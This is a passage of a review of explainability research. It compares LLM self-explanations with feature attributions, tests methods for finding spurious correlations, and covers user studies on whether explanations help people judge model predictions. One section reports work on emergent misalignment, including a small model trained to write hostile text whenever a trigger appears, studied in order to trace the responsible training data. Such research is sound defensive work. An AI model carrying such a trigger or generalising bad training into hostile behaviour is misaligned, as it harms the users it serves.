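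The test failed at first on two of the three datasets. On natural-language inference, for instance, the models gave almost every input the same label, so Mistral never changed its prediction even when the researchers masked the entire input. No explanation could do well there, so Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task and repeated the test. The table gives the share of predictions that changed in the two most informative settings: natural-language inference after fine-tuning, and the classification of medical biographies by speciality before fine-tuning, which the models already did accurately.

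| Words masked | Inference: Mistral | Inference: Llama 2 | Inference: Llama 3 | Biographies: Mistral | Biographies: Llama 2 | Biographies: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16.3% | 33.0% | 22.3% | 19.3% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| Size of gradient | 50.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 27.0% |
| Gradient times input | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 37.4% | 28.8% |
| Random | 27.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
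| Marked by people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 44.0% | 50.5% | 40.5% |

After fine-tuning, gradient times input did better than the models' own lists in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On inference, two of the three models' lists did worse than random choice. This may be partly because the models didn't always follow instructions. They sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that weren't in the text, which left fewer to mask.

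Fine-tuning may also have put the self-explanations at a disadvantage, because it trained the models to give labels, not to list words. On inference, agreement between Llama 3's lists and the words marked by people fell from 43 to 30 per cent after fine-tuning, while agreement for gradient times input rose from 45 to 49 per cent. The results on biographies before fine-tuning avoid this problem, but they vary by model. Attributions did better than self-explanations for Mistral and Llama 2, but Llama 3's own lists did better than every attribution. The dataset has only about a hundred biographies, so none of these differences is very precise. Masking also produces inputs unlike those in training, the same weakness that Kamp and colleagues and others found in deleting words.

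Attributions did better than written explanations in this test, but not by enough to assume that the written explanation is wrong whenever the two disagree. Words marked by people usually changed more predictions than the words picked out by either method, so both methods missed words that mattered.

Patil compared a model's explanations with evidence from separate classifiers instead of with an attribution. He had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, classify about 100,000 texts and explain its labels. He also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and took the five words in each text that most supported the classifier's label and the five that most opposed it. The table gives the share of those words that appeared in R1's explanations when the classifier was logistic regression.

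| Dataset | Supporting words, R1 correct | Supporting words, R1 wrong | Opposing words, R1 correct | Opposing words, R1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia topics | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News topics | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Patil concludes that the explanations follow the evidence in the text and are not just invented afterwards. The figures don't establish the second claim. He defines support and opposition relative to the classifier's label, and when R1 is wrong, the classifier will often have chosen a different label. Words that oppose the classifier's label may then support R1's. A model that picked its label first and then searched the text for a justification would produce the same pattern. The linear classifier also has no access to R1's computation. When Patil removed the supporting words from the news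 texts, R1's accuracy was 84.8 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent after random removals, so R1 did not depend heavily on the supporting words.

Parcalabescu and Frank introduced CC-SHAP, which uses feature attribution to compare a model's answer with its explanation. It computes Shapley scores for how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine between the two sets of scores. Suppose the three words of an input score 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the answer. If they score the same for the explanation, the cosine is 1. If they score 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the cosine is 0.26, and the explanation apparently draws on a different word from the answer. The method works for free text and requires no edits to the reasoning, but it takes so much computation that Sun and colleagues used it only to evaluate models, not to train them.

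A high cosine similarity shows that the same words affected the answer and the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation describes their effect correctly. For example, a model could write that the word "superb" counted against a film, and the scores might still match.

What researchers can check with an attribution therefore depends on what the written reason claims. If a lender's model writes that it rejected an applicant because of her income, but the attribution gives most of the score to her postcode, someone should investigate. The attribution may be wrong, as the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies, but rerunning the model a few times with a different income or postcode would show which feature affects the decision. Comparing an attribution with a chain of thought might also reveal a hint that the chain of thought leaves out, because the hint is part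 of the input and receives a score. Researchers can also score the chain of thought itself, since the model reads its own text before it answers. These scores would suggest which steps the answer relied on, but not why the model wrote them.

Many written reasons make claims that no list of attribution scores can confirm. These include background facts (such as that race tracks are not usually in people's yards), claims about what the input lacks, and most claims about how features combine. For example, the two lenders from the beginning have identical attributions for income and collateral. If both their models wrote "We require both", the sentence would be true for only one lender, and the attributions could not show which.

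## Does combining forms find faults that a single form misses?

Using a feature attribution with another kind of explanation might reveal a fault that neither reveals alone. Spurious correlations are a good test of this because researchers can plant one in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and see which explanations expose it.

Most of this research merges two forms into one explanation instead of showing them side by side. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, proposed training-feature attribution for text, which retrieves the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or those nearest to the input, and then scores the words inside them. In their illustration, a model classifies the tweet "yo! that's sick", and one of the influential training examples is the toxic tweet "shut up!". The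 method highlights the exclamation mark in the training tweet, which suggests that the model learned to associate it with toxicity. Someone reading the two tweets without the highlight could easily miss this.

### From an influential example to an influential word

Let I(t, i) be the influence score of training example i for test input t, and let the embedding of the example's j-th word consist of the d numbers e_j1 to e_jd. The method differentiates the influence score with respect to each of these numbers and averages the results:

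$$s_j=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\partial I(t,i)}{\partial e_{jk}}$$

A large score means that the example's influence is sensitive to that word. If the method retrieves nearest neighbours instead, it takes the derivative of their similarity to the input. The average is a crude summary because it measures the effect of raising all d numbers by the same small amount, not the effect of deleting or replacing the word.

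Hundreds of highlighted training examples are still a lot to read, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues add a counting step. For each test input, they take the 10 per cent of training examples with the highest influence and the 10 per cent with the lowest, pick the top-scoring word in each example, and sort these words by frequency. With 5,000 training reviews, this reduces 1,000 reviews to a short list of words. Another version, which doesn't use word gradients, trains a logistic regression to tell the most influential examples from the least influential by the words they contain, and lists the words with the largest weights.

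Counting works when the fault is a single word. If the fault is a relation between words, the user has to work out what the highlighted training examples have in common.

### Film ratings and shared words

Some film reviews include a rating such as 8/10, and a model can label these reviews from the rating without learning much about the rest of the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9 per cent of the predictions, and replacing it with 10 minus its value changed 34 per cent, so the model was using it. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among each method's top five words.

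Their other test with a known fault used sentence pairs from HANS. An attribution on such a pair cannot isolate the overlap, because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Ordinary training pairs also contain words that the two sentences don't share, so a method that keeps picking the shared words there suggests that the model relies on overlap. The table gives the success rates for both tests. RelatIF is the influence score that gives less weight to outliers.

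| Method | Ratings: a number in the top five words | Overlap: top word occurs in both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient on the test input | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients on the test input | 78% | not applicable |
| RelatIF alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| RelatIF, then gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF, then Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| RelatIF, then word classifier | 48% | not tested |
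| Nearest neighbours, then gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, then Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, then word classifier | 99% | not tested |

Three of the six combinations did better than Integrated Gradients alone on ratings, one did equally well and two did worse. The best one found the rating in almost every review, but someone looking for an unknown fault could not know which combination to pick. RelatIF with gradients was nearly perfect on ratings but barely better than RelatIF alone on overlap. Nearest neighbours with gradients did fairly well on both.

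The zero for RelatIF alone is weak evidence about whether influential reviews help a reader. To get a list of words from whole reviews, Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave every word in a review the same score, so very common words presumably filled the top five. The high figures are also hard to interpret. Inverting the rating changed only about a third of the predictions, yet the best methods listed the rating for nearly all the reviews. The rating may have had a smaller effect on the other predictions, but without a model that ignores ratings for comparison, we can't tell how often these methods would list the rating when it had no effect.

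### Faults that nobody had reported

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for unknown faults. They trained BERT on 5,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or harmless, and examined the tweets it misclassified. They found nothing unusual in the influential training tweets. They then tried the two methods that score words, excluding words on a list of hate-speech terms. Attribution on the test tweets ranked the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&" highest. Training-feature attribution gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

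To check these candidates, they masked each word or symbol in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the predicted label changed. Masking a random word changed 1.8 per cent of labels, while masking the candidates changed between 5.0 per cent (for "trash") and 33.3 per cent (for "white"). Both lists therefore contained words that affected the predictions, and each had four that the other lacked. Not all of them are clearly spurious, though, because "white trash" is an insult and a model has some reason to react to those two words.

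Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied a BERT model that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training questions often had the same form. Rewording such questions as "Is X and Y the same?" should not have changed any answers, but it changed 10 per cent of them. Asking "Is X different from Y?" should have changed every answer, but it changed only 23 per cent. The model had apparently learned to respond to the form of the question without fully using its meaning.

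By the paper's own tally, the combined method could reveal the fault in all four cases, but one of the simpler methods could too in each case. Attributions on the test input were enough for ratings and tweets, and influential examples were enough for word overlap and the form of the question. Someone who used both separately would have had a clue to every fault. The combined method saves the user from having to know which of the two to trust, and from reading long training examples without highlights.

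### Nine students looking for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then tested whether people could find faults this way. They planted words in film reviews so that the words predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive training reviews. In another, they replaced the names in positive reviews with six common first names. In a third, male pronouns appeared only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

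The participants were nine graduate students with experience of similar models. Each did three tasks, using a different method and looking for a different kind of planted word each time. In every task, the student saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the planted words and the label that went with them. They could also type in their own text and see the model's prediction.

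| Explanation | Planted words identified | Correct label given | Queries to the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential examples (RelatIF) | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Attribution on the input (Integrated Gradients) | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Training-feature attribution (RelatIF, then gradient) | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole influential reviews were almost useless here, and most students who had them gave up early. This difference is large and consistent with the tweet results. The advantage of the combined method over the attribution is much less certain. With nine students, 15.4 percentage points is equivalent to about 1.4 students finding all of the words instead of none, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no significance test.

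It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the explanation itself. Students with the combined method queried the model most, perhaps because the highlighted words gave them more ideas to test. The study had no group that could query the model without seeing an explanation, so it does not show how much queries alone would have helped. No one in the study received both an attribution on the input and a separate set of influential examples. The study compared an attribution with a method that replaces it, so it does not show whether adding a second explanation would have helped.

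The students also had two advantages that a developer often lacks. They knew that the fault consisted of particular words linked to the sentiment label, and they saw reviews that the model had misclassified because of those words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call reliance on a "good" validation set the biggest caveat of their method. Such a set is hard to obtain because validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. If every positive review in all three sets contains "cinematic", the model does well on all of them and makes few mistakes to investigate.

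### When users do not know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations under harder conditions. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to every image of one class. They called a model "spurious" if adding the signal to images of other classes made the model assign more than 85 per cent of them to the signal's class, and "normal" if the figure was below 10 per cent for every signal.

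They had both kinds of model, so they could measure false alarms as well as successes. They compared attribution maps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range for bone age across four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

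| Maps compared | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map and a map of the signal alone, for images with the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Normal and spurious models' maps, for images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Normal and spurious models' maps, for images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |

When an image contained the tag, the attributions highlighted it. They were much worse at highlighting the blur, which has no clear shape and covers the whole background. The second row shows that the normal model's maps for tagged images looked moderately similar to those of the model that relied on the tag, even though the normal model ignored it. A user who saw a highlighted tag could therefore reject a sound model.

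The last row concerns a user who doesn't know about the signal and happens to inspect images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the attributions give this user no useful warning. By their own rule of thumb, most of the similarities are weak, so the maps did change. But a developer normally has no sound copy of the model to compare it with. Even with a copy, the change might be hard to interpret, because two normal models trained with different random seeds might also produce rather different maps.

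They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when they supplied those as concepts, but not the blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, did not differ significantly between the normal and spurious models, so TCAV helps only a user who already suspects the tag.

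Ranking training images by influence gave a similar result. When the test image carried the tag, more of the spurious model's top-ranked training images carried it too. But a larger share also came from the test image's own class. Hanawa and colleagues treat a match in class as a minimum requirement for a good explanation, so the faulty model would look better than the sound one by that test.

In a separate study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

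| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. Among unwarned participants, all three explanations lowered that model's median from 4 to 3. These differences were statistically significant, but a rating of 3 indicates indecision. Influential examples lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so the participants who saw them apparently became more doubtful in general without learning to tell the two models apart.

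The two user studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' students knew what kind of fault to look for, saw inputs that contained it, and could test their guesses, yet those who had attributions still found less than a third of the planted words. Adebayo and colleagues' participants weren't warned about faults, and they rated the model instead of naming what was wrong with it. Neither study found influential examples very useful without highlights. Adebayo and colleagues tested each form separately, so their results don't show that a combination would have failed.

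### A patch that the input does not contain

Combining forms has a clearer advantage, in principle, for one kind of fault. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then trained an image network to distinguish sheep from cows. The network learned to use the square to identify sheep, so it often classified sheep without the square as cows.

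For one of these mistakes, they computed an attribution with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most support a class. It highlighted the sheep. The network made the mistake because the red square was missing, and a map of the test image had no square to highlight. (They show this for one image and one method. A method that compares the image with a baseline might have given the empty corner some score, but a user would hardly guess from this that a red square belonged there.)

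They then looked for the cause in the training data. They scored each training image by its gradient cosine with the test image, and differentiated this score with respect to the training image's pixels:

$$\text{map}_i=\nabla_{x_i}\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_t),\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)\big)$$

Here x_i is the training image, z_i is that image with its label, and z_t is the test image with its label. To reduce noise, they averaged the maps over many slightly altered copies of the training image. The most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

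The retrieval alone was weak evidence. The researchers had marked the sheep in the training set with red squares, so a search that returned sheep would also return red squares. The map showed that the square mattered more to the score than the animal did. A person might also have noticed that every sheep had a red square in the same place, but a less conspicuous signal would be harder to spot.

The method's maps depend on the test image as well as the training image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. In another case, the network mistook a sheep for a dog. The two training images that contributed most to this error were a photograph of a dalmatian and one of a dog with a sheep. In the second, the map highlighted the dog.

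Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted pixels affect training. They paired test images with influential images that the network had not yet trained on, kept only some of the pixels in each influential image, and replaced the rest with an average colour. Then they trained the network for one more step on the altered image. With the top 20 per cent of pixels, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078, whereas with a random 20 per cent it rose by 0.083. The highlighted pixels did better than random ones at every share tested up to 60 per cent. But the complete image lowered the loss by 0.218, more than any selection of its pixels did, so the maps left out much of what made the image useful. The test also covered only a single step at the end of training, so it can't establish which pixels mattered over the whole run.

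In a further experiment, the researchers varied the share of dog training images that carried a coloured patch from 0 to 100 per cent, then pasted the same patch onto test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network classified more of the patched ships as dogs, and a larger share of the highlighted training pixels fell inside the patch. This match between the maps and the network's behaviour is reassuring. However, the test images contained the patch, so an ordinary feature attribution might have found it too.

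### Tracing data to a concept

Influence scores usually concern one output, which can draw attention to incidental details. If a model gives someone advice on revenge and mentions identity checks along the way, the most influential training texts may be about identity checks. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the output with a concept, represented as a direction in the model's internal activations. Let v be that direction and a(x) the activations for the test input. The dot product of the two measures how strongly the concept is present, and its gradient takes the place of the test loss gradient in the usual formula:

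$$\nabla_\theta\langle v,a(x)\rangle^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Apart from its sign and a constant factor, this estimates how far training example z pushed the model's activations in the direction of the concept.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the top-ranked or bottom-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the models again. Another language model scored the "evilness" of the fine-tuned models' answers. Removing the top-ranked examples lowered this score more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence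 functions. Training on only the top 10 or 20 per cent could produce a model that was more "evil" than one trained on all the data.

The retraining is good evidence that the rankings identify data with a real effect. The study also suggests that the gradients are sometimes unnecessary. The simplest alternative takes the dot product of the concept direction and each training example's activations. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. On a real set of conversations, it gave the best results of all the methods. A model trained on the 5 per cent of conversations that it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But when the bad data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics, which don't look evil, this shortcut sometimes failed completely.

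Concept Influence has the same drawback as TCAV for finding an unknown fault, since the user has to choose the concept. Kowal and colleagues avoided this in one small experiment. They trained a tiny language model to write hostile text whenever a certain trigger appeared, then compared its internal features with those of the model before this training and used the new ones. Influence on these features separated the harmful training examples from the harmless ones well, although nobody had specified the trigger or the behaviour. However, the experiment required a copy of the model from before the fault, which the developer in Adebayo and colleagues' scenario does not have.

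### When two methods share a mistake

When an attribution, an influence score and a neighbour list all suggest the same fault, their agreement is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose one in ten suspected patterns is a real fault, and each of two methods flags 80 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the others. When one method flags a pattern, the probability that it is real rises from 10 to 31 per cent. If the methods err independently and both flag it, the probability rises to 64 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 31 per cent.

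Real methods fall in between, and many are closer to the second case than users might expect. Adebayo and colleagues compared their influence ranking with those of two other methods that rank training examples, and found average rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76, so a user would have learned little more from all three than from one. Kowal and colleagues found that methods based on the same concept direction gave similar scores. On most of the datasets, methods that use the same kind of gradients also gave similar scores, though to a lesser extent. If the direction for "evil" actually represents an informal tone, for example, every method that uses it will rank informal texts highly.

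In training-feature attribution, the two parts are linked even more directly, because the word scores are derivatives of the influence score. If the influence score is wrong, the word scores show which words contributed to the wrong number. A highlighted word in a retrieved example therefore can't confirm that the method retrieved the right example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the known problems of its parts.

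A pattern can also appear in all the retrieved examples because it is common in the training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) distinguish patterns in the data from patterns a model uses. They had a language model propose surface patterns in natural-language-inference data as short rules that a computer can check, and kept ten that were associated with a label. They then had another language model edit sentence pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern fell.

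BERT used nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, used only six. Neither used one of the strongest patterns, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. On film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 testable word patterns, even though such patterns typically raised the odds of a label about fivefold. Someone who saw one of these words in every influential review might well have reported a fault that BERT didn't have.

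Editing the input has weaknesses too. Ravuru and Srivastava note that an edit always changes something else about the sentence. They also removed co-occurring patterns together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern. In an audit of 100 edited pairs, six no longer had the correct label. But these errors have little to do with errors in gradients or representations, so an edit that changes the prediction adds evidence that a second explanation from the same gradients would not.

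A developer can change the inputs to test whether a model uses a pattern, and change the training data to test where the model learned it. For the sheep classifier, a developer could paste the red square onto photographs of cows and count how many are then classified as sheep, which takes minutes. Removing the squares from the training images and retraining takes longer, but would show whether the network learned its rule from them.

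## Which explanations help people judge a model's predictions?

A doctor with less than a minute to judge a model's prediction for a single X-ray usually can't alter the inputs or retrain the model, as a developer who suspects a fault can. She has to rely on what the system shows her. An explanation helps her if it leads her to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones.

### Accuracy, overreliance and complementary performance

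Decision accuracy is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as the share of a model's wrong predictions that people accept. A person and a model achieve complementary performance if they are more accurate together than either is alone.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer. If a is the model's accuracy, o is overreliance and u is the share of correct predictions that the person rejects, their joint accuracy is

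$$A = a(1-u) + (1-a)(1-o)$$

This is higher than the model's own accuracy only if (1 − a)(1 − o) is greater than au, meaning that the person catches more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose she catches half of the model's mistakes. If the model is right 62.5 per cent of the time, she can reject up to 30 per cent of its correct predictions before she does worse than the model alone. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, she can reject only up to 2.6 per cent. Complementary performance is therefore much easier to achieve in a study that includes many of the model's mistakes.

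An explanation can also raise people's accuracy just by making them accept more of a model's predictions. If their acceptance rate rises by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong predictions, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy rises by 4 points, even though they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. If the model is right only a third of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy by 3.3 points. Average accuracy can therefore be misleading unless researchers also report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions.

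### Examples that expose a mistake

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with nearest-neighbour explanations. In the study, 320 people judged whether an image network, ResNet-34, had labelled photographs correctly. Half judged photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, on which the network is right 73 per cent of the time. The other half judged photographs of 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the predicted label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's representation, but nobody saw both.

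The researchers used equal numbers of correctly labelled, mislabelled and adversarial images, so the network misclassified two-thirds of them. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap from Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
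| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's score for the label as high as possible. The heatmap of the most noticeable object comes from software that doesn't use the classifier.

On ImageNet, the nearest images helped more than any heatmap, although the difference was statistically significant only for Grad-CAM and the object heatmap. In one case, the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets all had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a participant could quickly see the mistake. The nearest images helped even though participants had seen a short definition and three typical images of the predicted class before each question.

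On dog images, people were significantly less accurate with either the nearest images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. The nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and most participants couldn't tell the two apart.

But this result depends heavily on the mix of images. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary images, with no adversarial ones and the usual proportions of easy and hard cases. On ordinary dog photographs, people shown the nearest images did best, at 82.9 per cent. A simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1 per cent, and people with heatmaps or no explanation scored lower than that. The mix probably matters because most explanations made people accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right but hurts when two-thirds are wrong.

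Heatmaps also seem to help more on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The confidence rule scored 80.8 per cent, people without an explanation 84.8 per cent, and people with the best heatmap 88.8 per cent. The nearest images also added about four points. In a further test on a mix of natural and adversarial ImageNet photographs, six machine-learning researchers who saw nearest images averaged 76.7 per cent and five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0 per cent, but these groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

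### When the examples come with the model's own errors

Examples can give a more direct warning if they show how the model did on similar cases. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared such examples with feature attributions. Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning. Half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed which of five professions an online biography described.

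Each participant first made 16 decisions alone, then made them again with the prediction of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. For eight of the decisions, they also saw a feature attribution from LIME. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar training examples, each with the model's prediction and the true label. The models were 80.8 per cent accurate on census data and 75.4 per cent on biographies, but the researchers chose cases so that the prediction was right in only 10 of the 16, or 62.5 per cent.

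The table gives the participants' accuracy. The split by whether the model was right follows from the study's counts of individual decisions.

| Task and help given | All cases | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, alone | 61.1% | 73% | 41% |
| Income, feature attribution | 60.6% | 86% | 18% |
| Income, examples | 71.1% | 91% | 38% |
| Biographies, alone | 60.0% | 68% | 47% |
| Biographies, feature attribution | 64.4% | 89% | 23% |
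| Biographies, examples | 71.2% | 85% | 49% |

People achieved complementary performance on both tasks with examples, but not with attributions. That is, with examples they did better than either they or the model did alone. People accepted more correct predictions with either type of explanation, but those with attributions also accepted many more wrong ones. On the income task, overreliance was 82 per cent with attributions and 62 per cent with examples.

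The complementary performance depends on how many of the models' mistakes the researchers included. Suppose the models had been as accurate as they were on ordinary test data, and people had responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the study. People with examples would then have scored about 81 per cent on income and 76 per cent on biographies, almost the same as the models alone. People with attributions would have scored about 73 per cent on both tasks, which is worse than the models alone.

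Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and with 13 people on each task the percentages are imprecise. The study is evidence that these examples were better than these attributions, but because no group saw the prediction without an explanation, it can't show how much either one helped.

The participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of why the examples worked. When the model had misclassified both of the similar cases, participants usually stopped trusting its prediction for the new one. The model had misclassified both similar cases in 23 decisions across the two tasks. It was wrong about the new case in all 23, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of them. In the other 55 decisions with examples where the model was wrong, they gave the right answer in only 14. The contrast is large, although the 78 decisions are not independent because several participants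 saw the same test cases.

The warning came from the labels at least as much as from the examples. The people who saw attributions had no comparable information about the model's errors. A short message that the model had been wrong about the two most similar people might have helped them just as much, but nobody tested this. Chen and colleagues also point to an earlier study by Wang and Yin in which examples gave no advantage over feature attributions. Wang and Yin showed participants only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants could not have received this warning.

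Many neural networks would have the same problem because they fit their training data so closely that they hardly ever misclassify a training example. The training examples nearest to an input would almost always be classified correctly, even when the network gets that input wrong. To warn users, a developer would have to retrieve labelled examples from outside the training data.

### A written reason, a heatmap, or both

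In both of these studies, each person saw one kind of explanation at a time. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) also tested a combination, so it comes closest to testing whether a user with an attribution gains from a second explanation. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, a system suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

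The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports. It wrote each one to fit the finding the system had already chosen. A wrong suggestion could therefore come with the kind of sentence a radiologist would write to support a right one.

Three expert radiologists decided which suggestions were right and rated how factually correct each explanation was. These ratings concern whether an explanation is true of the X-ray, not whether it is faithful to the model. An explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung even though the suggested diagnosis is wrong. The researchers counted the higher-rated half of each kind of explanation as correct and the lower-rated half as incorrect, and distinguished four cases:

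| | Incorrect explanation | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | reveals the mistake | makes the mistake convincing |
| Right suggestion | casts doubt on a good suggestion | supports a good suggestion |

The researchers expected explanations to help people when the explanation and the model's suggestion were both good or both bad, and to mislead them when one was good and the other bad.

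Written explanations alone led clinicians to rely too much on the model's suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians given only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those given a heatmap and 7.3 points less than those given both. When a wrong suggestion came with a correct explanation, clinicians given only text were 10.1 points more likely to accept it than those given no explanation. Their tendency to agree helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was incorrect, because the explanation was less likely to make them reject the suggestion.

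The next table gives the results for the combination. A positive number means that clinicians with both text and a heatmap were more accurate.

| X-rays | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| All | every other condition | not significant |
| Wrong suggestion | text alone | +7.3 |
| Right suggestion, incorrect explanation | text alone | −5.7 |
| Explanation as good or bad as the suggestion | no explanation | +6.3 |
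| Explanation as good or bad as the suggestion | text alone | +7.1 |
| Explanation as good or bad as the suggestion | heatmap alone | +4.5 |
| Explanation and suggestion at odds | not stated | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |

The paper also reports a gain of 4.3 points on the X-rays where explanation and suggestion were equally good or bad, but does not state the baseline. Some effects in the study were no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the combination still gave a significant gain on these X-rays.

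In the study by Kayser and colleagues, adding text to a heatmap made no significant difference across all X-rays. When the model's suggestion was wrong, the combination beat text alone by 7.3 points and the heatmap alone beat text by 6.2, so most of the reduction in overreliance came from the heatmap and adding text contributed only about one point. Their conclusion that the combination is the most useful kind of explanation is therefore too strong for a clinician who already has a heatmap.

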